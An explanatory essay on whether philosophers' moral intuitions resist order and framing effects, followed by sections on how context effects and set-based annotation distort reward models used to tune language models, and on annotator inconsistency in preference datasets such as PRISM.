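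Ethics may be regular, since wrong acts may share features that people could learn to recognise. Feedback is the harder condition to meet. A firefighter who misjudges a burning floor finds out when it collapses, but a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case gets no comparable correction. A student who approves of pushing the man in front of the trolley may hear objections from a teacher, but the teacher has no independent way of checking the answer either. Williamson replies that philosophical training does include some practice with feedback. Horvath accepts this but thinks it falls far short of chess training, in which players study thousands of positions and get reliable corrections from stronger players or computers.

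In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini examines the comparison of philosophy with mathematics and physics, and cautions against some comparisons between philosophy and other fields. One difference is that mathematicians can check a proof and physicists can run an experiment. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) note that there are no well-defined standards for identifying a moral expert, and that it is unclear whether expertise can exist without objective answers.

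However, a teacher can test whether order affects verdicts on a case without knowing the right answer. The teacher could give half a class Switch first and the other half Push first, then show everyone the difference. Philosophers could therefore get clear feedback on order effects even without any on moral truth. Horvath points out that standard training doesn't include such feedback, and that people are reluctant to accept that they are biased even when they are explicitly told about it.

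### Better judges who are still biased

An expert can deserve trust without being immune to bias. Horvath gives the example of a chess master rated 2400, who would beat an average club player rated 1800 in 97 percent of games and lose fewer than 1 percent. In a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, order affected how chess masters solved problems, but not how grandmasters did. Anyone choosing between the master's advice and the club player's should still take the master's.

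Horvath argues that philosophers have no such lead over laypeople. For example, Edouard Machery asked people to imagine that the mathematician Kurt Gödel had stolen his theorem from someone named Schmidt. Most philosophers of language think that the name "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. 84 percent of the philosophers of language in the study gave this answer, as did 77 percent of laypeople. This is weak evidence against expertise, because experts have little room to do better when most laypeople already give the answer considered right.

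Schindler and Saint-Germier defend a version of the expertise defence in which philosophers' verdicts could be preferable to laypeople's because philosophers are better informed, even if irrelevant factors affect both groups equally. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of philosophers judge a case correctly when cases are presented in one order and 70 percent do in the other, while the figures for laypeople are 70 and 50 percent. Order changes accuracy by 20 percentage points in both groups, but philosophers are more accurate in either order.

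Schindler and Saint-Germier compared 484 philosophers and non-philosophers on six thought experiments from outside ethics. They also tested skills such as recognising whether a case is possible and which of its details matter. According to Horvath, the groups' verdicts differed significantly in three of the six cases, and their skills also differed significantly. Schindler and Saint-Germier consider this support for their defence. Horvath is less impressed, because in five of the six cases the two groups' average verdicts were on the same side of the scale's midpoint.

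It is also hard to show that the philosophers' verdicts were better, because nobody has an independent way to check which verdicts are correct. Researchers can compare them with the verdicts most philosophers accept, but this assumes that philosophers are right, and it can be hard to establish what they accept. In the sixth case, someone sees a genuine object surrounded by convincing fakes, and the question is whether he knows what it is. The usual textbook answer is that he doesn't, but when Horvath and Wiegmann asked specialists in the theory of knowledge about cases of this kind, their average answer was that he does.

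This version of the defence gives a reason to ask philosophers rather than laypeople. It is less useful to a philosopher who wants to know whether her own verdict depends on the order in which she saw the cases. In the invented example, at least 20 in every 100 philosophers would answer differently if they saw the cases in the other order.

### Personality and free will

Philosophers' verdicts may also depend on their personalities. One study found that extraverted undergraduates were more likely to give compatibilist answers about free will, which hold that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, later tested whether knowing more about the free will debate would remove this link.

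Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will* describes a study of 121 people recruited through German mailing lists for philosophers and psychologists, including students. Participants filled in an extraversion questionnaire, read a story in which everything is determined, and rated their agreement with statements about free will. They then judged ten statements about the free will debate as true or false, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing a point for each mistake.

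People who knew more were less compatibilist, and their knowledge explained 9 percent of the variation in their answers. Warmth, one component of extraversion, explained about 5 percent more, roughly the same as among laypeople. Schulz and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't remove the bias.

This conclusion is too strong. The average score on the knowledge test appears to have been 1.5 out of 10, compared with 2.9 among the philosophy students who helped validate it, so not many participants can have been experts. The sample was also too small to show whether knowledge weakens the link between warmth and compatibilism, which had a correlation of only about 0.2 overall. If half the participants knew the debate well, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.4 in one half and zero in the other for the difference to be significant.

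Yaden and Anderson surveyed 314 professional philosophers, mostly professors, about their views on 30 philosophical questions, including free will. They found little or no sign that personality predicted these views. Their personality questionnaire had only two items for each trait, so they could have missed a weak link. They also asked about general positions, whereas Schulz and colleagues asked about a story. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined the existing studies and found a correlation of about 0.22 for stories about emotive acts such as murder, but 0.09 for unemotional questions (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.23). Personality may therefore influence reactions to vivid stories without having much effect on philosophers' considered views.

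Even a strong link with personality would be a different problem from a context effect, because an extravert might give the same answer every time, whatever the order or wording.

### Arguments and first reactions

Some philosophers think the dispute rests on a mistake about how philosophers work. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen denies that they characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. He and Max Deutsch examined well-known thought experiments and found that the philosophers who devised them gave arguments for their verdicts. For example, in 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man with a justified, true belief and argued that it wasn't knowledge because it was true only by coincidence. If philosophers rely on reasons like this, experiments on quick verdicts don't test their evidence.

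Horvath finds this persuasive and recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts. But he acknowledges that some don't, such as the moral philosopher Kamm, who openly relies on intuitions about cases. Arguments also need premises, and some of these may rest on intuition. Horvath replies that the premises are often general principles, which experimenters have rarely tested. The few tests on moral principles have given mixed results. The order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, but not in their second.

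People may also reach a verdict first and find an argument for it afterwards. Tomasz Wysocki gave participants arguments for and against saying that someone in a case like Gettier's has knowledge, and neither had a significant effect on their verdicts. This suggests that an argument given for a verdict may not have produced it, though it doesn't show that arguments never change philosophers' minds.

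Defenders can also object that an online survey doesn't engage philosophers' skill. Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that philosophers and laypeople are doing different tasks when they respond to a case that philosophers already know. A philosopher reading a trolley problem may recall a theory or an old debate, while a layperson is reacting to the story for the first time. Rini also suggests that philosophers may not pay close attention to such surveys, or may deliberately avoid forming an intuition because of their theories.

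Her point about familiarity makes comparisons between the groups harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why order affects philosophers at all. If they were recalling a settled view, order should make less difference. A survey is still a poor model of philosophical work, because philosophers normally discuss cases with colleagues who disagree. *Forming Impressions* describes much of philosophy as people persuading one another to adopt what they consider better intuitions.

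Discussion could correct order effects if philosophers had met the cases in different orders. But most probably met Switch before Push, because the literature developed in that order and teachers usually present the cases that way. If so, discussion may not help, because the same order has influenced everyone.

### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Most of these studies report no significant difference between philosophers and laypeople. This doesn't prove that the groups are equally susceptible, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size.

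Across all participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, presentation order changed the share who rated the two trolley cases equally by a little over 20 percentage points. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 11 points for the difference between the philosophers' shift and the other academics'. The study would almost certainly have detected complete immunity among philosophers, but had only about an even chance of detecting a difference if training had halved the effect. Defenders of philosophical expertise can therefore say that philosophers may have substantial partial protection.

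The claim that philosophical training protects moral intuitions is harder to defend for specialists in ethics. In the second study, order changed the specialists' answers by 30 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 50 points. In the first study, the shift among those with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics was 25 points, with a similar margin of error. Both intervals exclude complete immunity. The average of the two shifts is about 27 points (roughly 14 to 41), compared with 15 or 16 points among people without philosophical training in the first study. These results show no sign that specialists are protected, though they don't rule out a little protection.

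Researchers who want to show that two groups are equally susceptible should decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. This is difficult with philosophers because there aren't many of them. To reduce the margin of error from 11 points to 5, Schwitzgebel and Cushman would have needed nearly five times as many people in each group, including about 2,400 philosophers.

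Philosophers' verdicts may be unreliable even if laypeople's are worse. In the disease problem, the wording changed philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 39 to 55. This is a serious distortion whatever the figure for other academics. Because the comparison between the groups is uncertain, philosophical training may reduce the effect, but it does not eliminate it.

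### A defence for one effect at a time

In Daily Nous, Horvath and Wiegmann suggest a more limited defence. With enough data, philosophers might be able to show that they are less susceptible than laypeople to a particular distortion in particular circumstances. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* also argues for a conditional view of philosophers' expertise. The table applies this idea to the effects tested on philosophers.

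| Effect | Evidence on philosophers | Whether training seems to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Order of trolley cases | Large shifts in two studies | No, though it may reduce the effect |
| Lives saved or lost in the disease problem | Clear shifts in experiments by two teams | No |
| "Saved" or "killed" in the question (Focus) | No significant shift in one experiment | Possibly |
| Grouping of gains and losses (Accounting) | A weak shift in one experiment | Unclear |
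| Extra options | A shift in one experiment | No sign of it |
| Decoy | A weak shift in one experiment | Unclear |
| "You" or a named person | Conflicting results, with none in the larger studies | There may be no effect to resist |
| Smell of a cleaning product | A shift in one experiment, but similar studies have not held up | There may be no effect to resist |

Only Focus, where the effect was significant among laypeople but not among philosophers, gives the defence any real support. The experiment on extra options had the opposite pattern. According to Horvath, expert ethicists were affected by whether they saw the version with two options or the one with six first, while the effect on laypeople wasn't significant. If Focus shows that philosophers are less susceptible, then by the same reasoning this experiment shows that they are more susceptible. Neither conclusion is safe without a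 direct comparison of the effects in the two groups.

Training might help in Focus but not in the disease problem because the Focus story gives both outcomes, and only the final question mentions one without the other. A careful reader can therefore answer from the whole story. In the disease problem, people read only about lives saved or only about deaths, and have to work out the other description themselves. If this explains the difference, philosophers should do better on a disease problem that gives both numbers and changes only the question. Nobody seems to have tested this on philosophers.

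Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which distortions they resist, and they doubt that such partial protection deserves to be called expertise. Kahneman and Klein similarly observe that people in other professions often have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others, and may not know which are which. A defence that claims philosophers resist only some distortions would therefore need a separate experiment for each one, and probably for each kind of case.

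Philosophers can make their evidence more reliable even if order and wording affect their own judgments. Before relying on a verdict about a case, they could randomly assign colleagues to different wordings and orders of presentation and check whether the answers differ. Colleagues who already know the case may have been influenced by the order in which they first encountered it, so those who haven't seen it would provide a better test.

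## What a reward model learns when choices depend on the set

A reward model gives each response a single score, so if annotators' choices depend on the other responses they saw, part of that dependence ends up in the scores. This can happen even when every annotator is perfectly consistent.

### Picking the best of several

Suppose annotators see n responses to a prompt, x₁ to xₙ, and pick the best, y. The developer then looks for the scores r that minimise

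L(r) = − Σ ln [ e^r(y) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(xₙ)) ],

where the sum runs over all the picks in the data. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the actual pick, so the loss is low when the model expects what annotators did. With two responses per set, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With more, it applies Luce's rule, so it assumes IIA.

Xu and colleagues show how a reward model can rank responses wrongly when annotators choose from a set of three. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response, 40 percent prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the kind they prefer. Two of the three responses are the majority's kind. The majority splits evenly between them, so each gets a share of 0.3 and the minority's response gets 0.4. The reward model can match these shares exactly by scoring the minority's response higher than the others by ln(4/3),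 or about 0.29. It then predicts that 57 percent of people would choose the minority's response when it is paired with either of the others, but only 40 percent would. If annotators had seen one response of each kind, the model would have scored the majority's response higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

The error in this example comes from differences in taste, not from anyone's bias. Those differences split the votes, as they did between two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth. The split violates IIA, an assumption of the model, but it doesn't violate regularity.

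Tuning can turn a small error in the scores into a large error in the language model's output. Developers usually reward high-scoring responses but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model writes the majority's kind 80 percent of the time, or odds of four to one. After tuning, the odds are 4 × (3/4)^k, where k is the weight on the scores relative to the penalty. The model then writes the majority's kind 75 percent of the time if k is 1, 18 percent if k is 10, and almost never if k is 100. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, k grows with the amount of data, so collecting more picks makes the result worse. They prove that direct preference optimization, which tunes the language model on the picks without a separate reward model, fails in the same way.

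### How large a majority has to be

The language model usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so the mix varies from set to set. Suppose each of the n responses has probability q of being the majority's kind, and a share p of people prefer that kind. Xu and colleagues prove that for sets of three or more, with enough data, the tuned model will almost always write the minority's kind if p is less than

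F(q) = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ).

F(q) is the average share of majority-kind responses in sets that contain both kinds. If both kinds had the same score, the reward model would predict that people pick the majority kind about this often. If people pick it less often, training lowers the majority kind's score.

For example, when q is 0.8 and n is 3, four in five of the sets that contain both kinds have two majority-kind responses, and one in five has one. The average share is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.60. The table gives the threshold for other set sizes.

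| Responses in each set | Share of people who must prefer a kind for it to score higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 0.50 |
| 3 | more than 0.60 |
| 4 | more than 0.66 |
| 5 | more than 0.70 |
| 10 | more than 0.78 |

With two responses, the more popular kind always scores higher. With three, a 60 percent majority is exactly at the threshold, so the theorem predicts failure for a majority of that size only when there are four or more responses. The threshold also rises with q, so the more often a language model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be for training to preserve that behavior.

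The proof assumes that people are indifferent between responses of the same kind and that the reward model scores them equally. Real annotators would sometimes choose a well-written response of the other kind, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as predictions.

### A test on one question

Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 as the annotator, prompting it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30 percent of cases and as someone who wanted to learn more in the rest. It picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70 percent of the time, whether the choices were one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

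They trained a small reward model on either 800 picks from pairs or 800 picks from sets of four, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it predicted about 70 percent of the picks correctly, about the best that fixed scores can do when annotators split 70 to 30. After training on sets of four, it predicted fewer than half correctly, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The theory predicts this result. In a set of four, each GPT-4 answer gets about 23 percent of the picks on average and the shorter GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent, so the GPT-3.5 answer should score about 0.25 higher.

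The test shows that the error can occur in a real reward model, but not how often it occurs in practice. It used a language model instead of people, and every set of four had the same lopsided mix. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results.

### What a full ranking adds

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a pick from several responses into pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help in their three-response example. A pick shows only that one response beat the other two, so the minority's response wins 40 times for every 30 losses against each of the others, and its fitted lead is still ln(4/3). In each comparison, the remaining 30 people chose the third response, and their picks don't show how they would have ranked the two being compared.

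A full ranking would show this, because those 30 people would put the minority's response last, and each of the majority's responses would then beat it 60 to 40. Developers can split the ranking into pairs or fit the Plackett-Luce model to it, which treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on. The table applies each method to the same 100 people.

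| What annotators do | How the developer fits the scores | Lead of the majority's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one response of each kind | Bradley-Terry | 0.41 |
| Pick the best of three | Luce's rule | −0.29 |
| Pick the best of three | Split into pairs | −0.29 |
| Rank all three | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Rank all three | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 |

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure. Here that loss does no harm, and splitting gives a more accurate lead than Plackett-Luce. Both methods at least put the right kind first when they use a full ranking.

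### If annotators showed an attraction effect

A true attraction effect would cause a different error. In an invented example, 100 annotators split evenly between responses A and B. When they also see a flawed copy of A, 57 choose A, 40 choose B and 3 choose the copy. A reward model fitted to these three-way choices scores A higher than B by ln(57/40), or 0.35, and predicts that 59 percent would choose A over B in a pair, when only 50 percent do. A's rise from 50 to 57 violates regularity, so differences in taste can't explain it.

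Full rankings wouldn't fix this, because annotators drawn to A by the copy would also rank A above B. Adding an equal number of direct comparisons between A and B would only reduce the lead to 0.17.

If flawed copies of A and B were equally common, the errors would roughly cancel out. But a language model probably produces more variants, including flawed ones, of the kind of answer it already tends to give. An attraction effect would then raise the score for that kind of answer, while vote splitting would lower it. The two errors could offset each other, so the final scores wouldn't show how large either was. If the copies caused a repulsion effect instead, both errors would lower the score.

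### How a third response gets in

If annotators only ever see two responses to each prompt, there is no decoy, and the attraction effect can't arise within a comparison.

Other formats do show a third response. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to collect feedback: choosing between two outputs, rating each one, and ranking several. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as an early example of ranking. People also pick from longer lists in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues give the example of customer service software that suggests several replies to a human agent, who picks one or writes their own. The developer can then train on the agent's choice.

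Earlier items in a session may also influence a comparison. An annotator who compares A with its flawed copy, then A with B a minute later, may still remember the copy when judging the second pair. Experiments on products give some reason to take this seriously. In Simonson's battery test, a third battery that nobody could buy shifted choices between the other two, and Shen and Liu found that decoys affected choices people made after the decoys were gone. Neither experiment involved written answers. Developers can reduce the risk by giving different annotators different pairs from the same prompt, or by putting unrelated prompts between those pairs.

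Recent descriptions suggest that pairs are still the main format. The 2025 textbook calls them one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback, and *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit as the standard pipeline. But researchers also use longer lists. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* discusses rankings as a way to train simulated robots, and *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching language models to follow complex instructions, uses a loss that compares one preferred response with several others. This loss has the same form as the one that fails in Xu and colleagues' example. Whether it fails here depends on how the preferred response is selected. If the other responses are rejected only because they break the instructions, there may be no divided group of raters whose votes could split. These sources describe methods in general and don't show how often large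 developers use each one.

### Why developers might want more than pairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rankings partly because ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs. It also claims that models trained on rankings learn an absolute scale of reward. This is wrong for the Plackett-Luce model, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

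A better argument is that pairs hide some differences between people. When dog lovers and cat lovers choose between any two of the guesses "dog", "cat" and "feline", the votes split evenly, just as they would if the three guesses were unrelated. When they choose among all three, "dog" gets 50 percent of the votes and "cat" and "feline" get 25 percent each, which suggests that "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people.

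Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the value of each response follows a bell curve across people, and the values of two responses can rise and fall together. They show that a developer can't learn these correlations from choices between pairs, however many they collect, but can learn them from choices among three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar result, that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

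So a developer who wants to learn how tastes differ has a reason to use formats that also allow decoy effects. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' model can handle vote splitting because it doesn't assume IIA. But it is a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity and can't represent a true attraction effect. If annotators showed one, the fitted model would attribute it to something else.

### What can still go wrong with pairs

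A reward model fits one set of scores to the whole pool of comparisons, so a response can change the relative scores of A and B even if it never appeared as a third option next to A or B. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate if every pair is equally common.

Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, while B beats C 75 percent of the time. A's average win rate is 60 percent and B's is 57.5, so A ranks first. Now add a near-copy of C with the same results against A and B. A's average stays at 60 percent, but B's rises to 63.3 because B also beats the copy 75 percent of the time. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about any pair. Ranking by average win rate therefore violates Arrow's version of IIA, even if the people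 who supplied the comparisons showed no context effect.

Near-copies can also affect how well annotators notice differences. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful annotator would find, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is any pull from order or from features that stand out. The Bradley-Terry model fits well if β is the same for every pair and η is zero. But suppose C is a copy of B with a wrong date. Annotators comparing B with C spot the error, and 75 percent choose B. A is better than both but takes a completely different approach, so annotators comparing A with C often miss the error, and only 55 percent choose A. If A also beats B 52 percent of the time, the majority is right about every pair. But B's average win rate is 61.5 percent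 and A's is 53.5, so the reward model ranks B first.

Xing proves that choices alone can't separate quality from attention. When choices split almost evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious fault that few people notice. Halving the attention also quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, Xing found more inconsistency between pairs than chance would produce. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could differences between voters.

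Some training methods also favour ideas that can be worded in many ways. Xu and colleagues show this for inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model write each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and uses the model's own probability of writing a response as its score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings. If the rival idea also has 10, the trained model expresses the preferred idea 60 percent of the time, as intended. If the rival has 100, this falls to 13 percent, because there are ten times as many rival wordings and each is still as likely as before relative to a wording of the preferred idea. Xu and colleagues expect this to push models towards longer responses, since a long message can be worded in more ways than a short one.

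### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues deal with near-copies by weighting the comparisons. They represent each response as a point in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights.

They illustrate this with three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third point at (0.9, 1), the pair has a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two points have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. Without weighting, the copy would raise that corner's share of the points from a third to a half. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the standard fit but barely changes the weighted fit if the copy is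 close enough.

They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With weighting, the scores stayed roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

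The method needs a good measure of similarity. Its proof assumes that people value similar responses similarly, but a copy with a wrong date may have nearly the same wording as the original and be much worse. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas developers often generate new responses for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one response. Even then, weighting can't correct an annotator's choice that a decoy has influenced.

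### Choosing by majority

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes replacing scores with a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability. When a random person chooses between a response drawn from the maximal lottery and one drawn from any other lottery, the maximal lottery's response wins at least half the time on average. If one response beats every other in a direct vote, it gets a probability of 1.

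In the paper's simulation, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, which explains why adding green switched the standard method's choice from blue to red. But blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always chooses blue, with or without green. When majorities form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by equal margins, the maximal lottery chooses each colour with probability one third.

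A language model trained by a related method behaved almost exactly this way. In the cyclic case, standard training settled arbitrarily on one colour. These experiments used only three possible answers and 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population, so they give little idea of how well the method works with long texts.

The maximal lottery would also choose A in both of the examples above where the standard fit ranks B above A, because A wins every direct vote. But the result is only as reliable as those votes. If a developer converts picks from Xu and colleagues' sets of three into pairs, the minority's response wins each direct comparison by 40 to 30, and the lottery chooses it. The paper itself warns that developers must correct for annotators' tendency to favour a response because of its position. Majority rule also ignores how strongly people prefer a response. If 51 percent slightly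 prefer one response and 49 percent strongly prefer another, the lottery always chooses the first.

### Scores that depend on the set

The most direct remedy is to let a response's score depend on the other responses in the set. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, add a term for how much each option raises or lowers the appeal of every other option. The term for a decoy's effect on its target would be positive. With ten options, their model has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 in the standard model.

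They prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine these terms. For example, if people choose three options 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time, the model can match these shares while predicting anything about pairs. A developer with choices only from pairs, or only from sets of three, therefore can't use the model to detect context effects. Choices from every possible pair and every possible set of three would be enough, provided there are more than three options in total.

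*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that takes the options' features as input, so it can make predictions about options that weren't in its training data. It can also model how two or more options jointly affect the appeal of another. This is necessary for modeling the compromise effect, because an option is in the middle only when there is an extreme on each side. The developer sets how many options can interact, which makes the fitted effects easier to interpret.

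Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on large records of real choices. For journeys in London, it gave travellers' actual choices an average probability of 53 percent, compared with 51 percent for RUMnet, a neural model that ignores context effects. For hotel bookings on Expedia, the figures were 8.0 and 7.6 percent. These averages are geometric means calculated from the reported losses. The gains are small, and they don't show that travellers were drawn to decoys, because context terms can also capture vote splitting. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the model on chatbot responses.

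Tuning a language model also requires a score for each response on its own, which the data don't determine without further assumptions. The data can determine how two responses would compare without a third, but showing annotators the pair is a simpler way to find out. Context terms are therefore most useful for data that already contain sets of different sizes. If all the sets are the same size, a developer could show comparable annotators a random sample of the same responses in pairs and check for violations of regularity, which vote splitting can't cause.

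## Evidence from the people and models that label preference data

A decoy can distort a reward model only if annotators respond to it, and no published experiment seems to have tested this on people. Such an experiment would add a flawed response to a pair and check whether annotators then chose differently between the original two. Xu and colleagues state that human preferences between messages violate IIA, but they infer this from their example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" rather than from annotator data. The closest evidence comes from studies of how steady annotators' judgments are and what changes them.

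### Sets of four in PRISM

PRISM is a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people talked with language models on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message. The conversation then continued with the model the person rated highest, which gave two answers to each later message. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that participants rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and couldn't see the underlying score from 1 to 100.

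Decoys are possible in this format. PRISM contains 68,371 rated responses from 8,011 conversations. If every later message got two responses, about 44 percent of the responses came from opening sets, which had almost four responses on average. Participants probably compared the responses in a set as they rated them, so a response's score may partly depend on the others in its set.

### When the same person gives different scores

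Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had given different scores to similar material. They used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

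Neither figure measures inconsistency alone. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical responses. Nearly all the others involved different answers to the same prompt, and liking one answer more than another isn't inconsistent.

An appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same level of similarity, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs. This rate fits better with the average score difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM. If 80 percent of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce an overall average of 23.7. The larger pool probably includes many different answers from the same set, which people would score differently.

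The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. Scoring the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would be right, but would still count towards the 35.7 percent. At least 106 of the 240 inconsistencies appear to be of this kind.

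The three equivalent pairs give a better measure. For these, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent by more than 30.

| What both prompts asked about | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
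| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2 |

The difference between the reactor prompts looks like a framing effect, because people rated one wording as more harmful on average. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, but the averages hardly differed, so the changes must have largely cancelled out. The wording may have affected people in opposite ways, or their scores might have varied that much even if the wording had stayed the same. PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell which from their scores.

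In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about burying a geocache.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning scores from people with no real opinion, and another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. They based these classes mainly on the content, reasoning that no genuine preference could explain such different scores for a greeting.

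The other responses in the set could explain why the same response received different scores. Someone who opens with "Hello" sees up to four greetings, and might give one of them 100 if the other three are garbled but 50 if they are warmer. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the response and the model, but not the other responses in the set. Anyone with the full dataset could check whether repeated responses scored lower when the responses beside them were better.

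Some repeats may have come from a single set, because one model answered each message after the opening one twice, and its two answers could be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as separate occasions, but if any came from the same set, the person gave different scores to two copies of the same text, and the competing answers couldn't explain the difference.

The other responses in a set could affect a response's score without producing an attraction effect. For example, a poor response might raise the scores of all the others equally, leaving their order unchanged. This would change what a reward model learns from the raw scores, but not what it learns from which response won.

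### Strict or unreliable annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent annotators would change the verdicts in PluriHarms. They divided how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much that person's scores varied among randomly chosen prompts. Annotators with above-average ratios rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five annotators that decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the half of annotators with the higher ratios changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

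This measure doesn't use repeated ratings, so it can make discerning annotators look unreliable. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm as very harmful gets a lower variation score than one who distinguishes requests for safety advice from requests for methods. The filter may therefore have kept strict annotators rather than reliable ones.

The appendix gives another reason for caution, since some verdicts evidently change whichever half remains. Panels from the less variable half reached a different verdict than panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the more variable half did so on 11.

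Annotators' traits did little to predict their variation. Ghafouri and colleagues considered age, sex, race, education, income, politics and several psychological measures for 97 people. Judging from their model, about half of the remaining variation was between themes and only 11 percent was between annotators. More educated people were no steadier, but the model didn't include subject knowledge or annotation practice, which are different from general education.

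### Choices swapped after the fact

*Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked the person why they chose it. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading saying that the person had selected it.

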